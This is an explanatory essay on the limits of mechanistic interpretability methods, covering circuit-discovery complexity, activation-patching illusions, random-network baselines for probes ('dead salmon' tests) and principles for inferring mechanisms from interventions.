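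Gershman uses the drug L-DOPA to illustrate the trouble with prediction. L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. A program might learn to predict from patients' headaches whose symptoms will improve. But if the patients take a painkiller, their headaches stop while their symptoms still improve, so the predictions fail. Predictions based on a causal relation stay correct after such an intervention, and finding a causal relation requires intervening on the system's parts. Gershman's worry applies well to the brain scans that Feghhi and colleagues re-examined, where sentence length and position accounted for much of the language models' success. It applies less to the studies that used a network to design new images or sentences and then tested them on living brains, because those researchers intervened, at least on the input.

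His case against neuroscience's methods rests on proofs that circuits are hard to find, on interventions that point to the wrong part of a network, and on simplified models that fail on new data. He also cites the microprocessor study as a sign that neuroscientists have known of the problem for nearly a decade and kept using these methods because they had no better ones.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

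A network with 10 units contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of units, because each unit is either in the set or out of it. A network with 100 units contains 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that tested a billion sets per second would get through every set in the smaller network in about a microsecond, but would need about 40 trillion years for the larger one.

A search can be easy even when there are a huge number of candidates. A list of 100 names has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, but a computer can sort it almost instantly because it doesn't have to try them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether a similar shortcut exists for finding circuits in multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of transformers.

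One of their problems is to find a circuit of at most a given size that produces the network's output for a single input while everything else is switched off. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large family of problems, many from scheduling and logic, in which a fast method for one would provide a fast method for all. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the network's size, such as n³, rather than like 2ⁿ. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The problem is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Finding a circuit remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size.

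If the common belief is right, these worst-case proofs rule out a fast method that succeeds on every network, but not one that succeeds on most of the networks people train. Airlines schedule their crews every day although the general problem is NP-hard, because real timetables are far from the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues note that the single-input problem can be translated into a standard logic problem for which good practical software exists. They doubt that trained networks are easy cases, since existing methods often find circuits that disagree with one another or don't reproduce the network's behaviour. But those failures may be due to the methods as much as to the networks. Gershman calls the complexity barriers "insurmountable", which is stronger than the proofs justify.

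Some weaker questions can be answered quickly even in the worst case. Suppose a researcher lines up 100 units and keeps only the first 50. If the network still gives the right output, the researcher tries 25, and if not, 75. By continuing to halve the gap, the researcher can find in seven tests a number, say 38, where the output is right with the first 38 units but wrong with the first 37. Adolfi and colleagues call those 38 units a quasi-minimal circuit, because they are enough to produce the output and at least one of them, unit 38, is necessary to the circuit. Many of the other 37 may be useless.

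A researcher who suspects 10 particular units can also check every combination of them on one input with 1,024 tests, however large the rest of the network is.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) tested circuits in small vision models with verification software, which can prove a statement about infinitely many inputs at once. For each circuit, the software proved that the circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full network's output for every image in a small range around the chosen examples. Circuits that researchers had found by testing sample images had no such guarantee, and tiny changes to the images were enough to make their outputs stop matching the network's. The guarantee doesn't extend to images outside the range, and proving it for a large language model would take far more computation.

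Hadad and colleagues also explain why a circuit can look as small as possible when it isn't. In a version of their example that uses addition, three parts contribute x, y and −y to an output, which is therefore x. Removing any one part makes the output wrong, so a search that removes one part at a time keeps all three. Removing the last two together leaves a correct circuit with a single part. A lesion study would also wrongly class y and −y as essential, although they only cancel each other.

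### Edits in the wrong place and summaries that fail

A researcher can correctly predict the effect of changing part of a network while being wrong about what that part does. For example, a language model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" because layer 8 adds 5 to the score for Paris, while Rome has a score of 1. Editing layer 20 to add 6 to Rome's score would make the model answer "Rome", even though the model didn't store the tower's location in layer 20. Gershman refers to similar findings in real networks, where researchers changed the output in specific ways by altering weights outside the part that localisation had identified. A successful edit is useful for showing where someone can control an answer, but it is weak evidence of where the network stores the information.

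Activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a network into another, can produce a subtler illusion, which Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described in 2023. Suppose a network with a few units uses one of them to tell animals from vehicles, but a researcher is studying two others. Unit 1 is 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, but no later part of the network uses it. Unit 2 is always 0, but the network would answer "animal" if it rose to 1.

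The researcher copies activity only along the diagonal, the direction in which both units rise together. An animal picture gives (1, 0), whose component along the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5). A vehicle picture gives (−1, 0), whose component is (−0.5, −0.5). Replacing the vehicle's component with the animal's changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which turns unit 2 on and makes the network call the vehicle an animal. The diagonal looks like the network's animal signal, though neither unit influences the answer in normal operation. Copying both units completely would reveal the problem, because it gives (1, 0), which leaves unit 2 off and the answer unchanged. The researcher should be suspicious when copying part of the activity has an effect that copying all of it doesn't.

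Simplified models fail for a different reason. Many methods summarise a network's activity by keeping only the few directions in which it varies most. Suppose a network that checks computer code uses one direction for the number of open brackets and another for whether a bracket is round or square. If 99 percent of the brackets in the sample are round, the second direction hardly varies, and a summary that omits it treats every bracket as round. That summary gets the type right for 99 percent of the brackets in the sample, but for only half of those in new code that uses both types equally. Gershman cites real cases in which a summary described a model well on its training data and failed on a different kind of data. Adolfi and colleagues' results help to explain these failures, since matching a network on known inputs is easier than matching it on all inputs, and most methods attempt only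 the easier problem.

### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. The standard analysis of the time found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the task.

The analysis tests each of the thousands of places in a scan, so some can pass by chance. If a scan has 50,000 places and each has a one in 1,000 chance of passing through noise alone, about 50 will pass, even in a dead fish. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here, keeping the chance of any false result below 5 percent would require a threshold of one in a million for each place. Bennett and colleagues had left out such a correction to make this point, and no places passed once they applied it.

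*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to artificial networks, replacing the dead salmon with a network that has random weights and has learned nothing. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a random version of BERT, an older language model, and looked for activity that correlated with whether the review was positive. They found plenty of such activity when they didn't apply a correction. A probe trained on the activity also predicted whether reviews were positive better than chance.

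Correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve the problem with the probe, because its success isn't noise. "Awful" and "superb" enter the network as different numbers, and after random processing they are still different, so a probe can learn to tell them apart. Comparing the probe's accuracy with guessing is therefore the wrong test. The researchers propose comparing it with the accuracy of the same probe on many random networks:

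p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of random networks and k is how many of them do at least as well as the trained one. If two of 100 random networks do at least as well, p is 3/101, or about 0.03.

The test used 100 random networks per task. Probes for positive and negative reviews beat guessing in every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better than on the random versions in any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, significantly beat the random versions only in the middle layers. In a third test, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, another small language model. The model's fixed list of numbers for each word, before any processing, already accounted for about 45 percent of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent by the end, while the trained layers did better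 than the random ones by a modest but clear margin.

BERT may still represent sentiment. Averaging its activity over a sentence may be a poor way to detect it, and the later layers did show a rising trend. But any study that reports a probe's accuracy without this comparison, including many studies of "world models" and "truth directions", may be describing the words in the prompt rather than what the network did with them.

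*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes a problem that better statistics can't fix. Suppose A and B are both copies of an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the network's normal behaviour perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. The two circuits are the same size, so choosing the smallest doesn't settle which is right, and neither does more data on normal behaviour. Interventions show that both are incomplete. If a researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, so the right description includes both A and B.

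### What full access solves

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists reasons for optimism about interpretability in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can read, edit and copy the whole network. They can also adjust an image, starting from random noise, until it strongly activates a unit, which helps to tell a detector of dogs' heads from a detector of ears. Image networks often reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, so there are fewer distinct units to study. Olah counts about 1,000 in the early stages of InceptionV1, compared with about 150 million neurons in human V1.

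This access comes close to solving the dead-salmon problem. A researcher can randomise a network's weights in seconds, whereas nobody can randomise the synapses of a living brain while leaving its anatomy alone. Twenty random versions are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, without any retraining. Access also resolves the tie between A and B if the researcher thinks of the right intervention. Finding that intervention can be the hardest part in a large network, where a backup may take over only for certain inputs.

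Access helps less with the illusions. It makes the checks easy to run, such as copying both units as well as the diagonal, but someone has to suspect the problem first. Dhawan had complete access to flyvis, but averages from the wrong clip still produced circuits with no path from input to output. A researcher can also run a simplified model on as much new data as time allows, but some kinds of input will always remain untried.

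Olah values the fact that researchers everywhere can study exact copies of InceptionV1 and build on one another's findings, but they may end up with detailed knowledge of one network's peculiarities. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, its last layer became much easier to interpret. The 50 versions of flyvis gave different answers even though they had the same architecture. Researchers can address this problem by training several versions of a network, which is easy for a small model and very expensive for a large one.

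Access to a system's workings does not reduce the number of possible circuits. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, prove that understanding a system through its circuits, even approximately, remains hard after all practical obstacles to studying it are removed. This is another worst-case result, so although access cannot guarantee such understanding, it may still be enough for a particular network.

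Jonas and Kording had complete access to the microprocessor and still didn't recover its design, but this doesn't refute Olah, because they deliberately worked under some of neuroscience's restrictions. They considered running simple custom programs on the chip to isolate one operation at a time, but left this for the future because experimenters can't do the equivalent with an animal. Researchers who study language models routinely do something similar by writing a thousand prompts that differ in one word.

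Jonas and Kording also mention a demanding standard, under which someone understands a part well enough when they can replace it with one they built. Olah says that Cammarata and colleagues did this in 2021, when they rebuilt a large part of an artificial network from scratch and inserted it into the model. Their work shows that researchers can explain a learned circuit in full, though nobody has come close to rebuilding a whole language model this way.

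### From a decoded number to a mechanism

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report which alternatives their evidence rules out. The five principles in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, by Hu and colleagues, put those alternatives in a useful order. To illustrate the principles with an invented example, suppose a language model reads short stories about boxes entering and leaving a shop, then answers how many remain. A probe decodes the current number of boxes from layer 10 with 95 percent accuracy.

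Before applying the principles, Hu and colleagues want to know how much of a result depends on the measurement. The researcher runs the same probe on random versions of the model and gets 40 percent accuracy, so the model's training accounts for much of the 95 percent. Accuracy also stays high for numbers that were not in the probe's training data, so the probe probably did not memorise examples.

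A direction across many units seems more likely to carry the number than a single "box-counting unit", although later evidence could change this. The best single unit gives 30 percent accuracy, and removing the best 20 units lowers the probe's accuracy only to 93 percent.

So far, the researcher has shown only that the number can be read from the activity in layer 10. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher moves that activity along the direction from 7 to 9 without changing the story. If the model still answers 7, layer 10 contains the number but the model relies on something else. Suppose instead that the model answers 9, and that copying the whole layer from a story with 9 boxes has the same effect. The diagonal illusion is then unlikely.

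The model evidently depends on this activity, which might be a running total that the model updates after each event or a finished answer that it computes separately each time. To tell which, the researcher adds 2 to the number halfway through a story. If the number is a running total, the final answer should be 2 too high after three more boxes leave, or 4 too high if the shop doubles its stock instead. If the model recounts from the text each time, the final answer should be correct.

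Even if the predictions for a running total hold, the researcher still has to find out how the parts work together. Hu and colleagues draw here on a study of mice by Nuo Li and colleagues (2016). While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, activity in both halves of its brain predicts the movement. When Li's team briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. Each half could evidently keep the plan and restore it in the other. The language model might similarly keep two copies of its total. If disturbing either copy alone has only a brief effect and disturbing both ruins the answer, a description that includes only one copy is incomplete.

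Finally, the researcher checks what stays the same in other models. If five retrained versions all keep a running total but use different units, the explanation should be about the total and not the units. If three of them recount the boxes at the end, the explanation applies only to the other two. Even if every version kept a running total, the idea that people do the same when they follow such a story would be only a hypothesis. Hu and colleagues would want separate evidence, such as an experiment that interrupts people halfway through and tests whether they already know the number.
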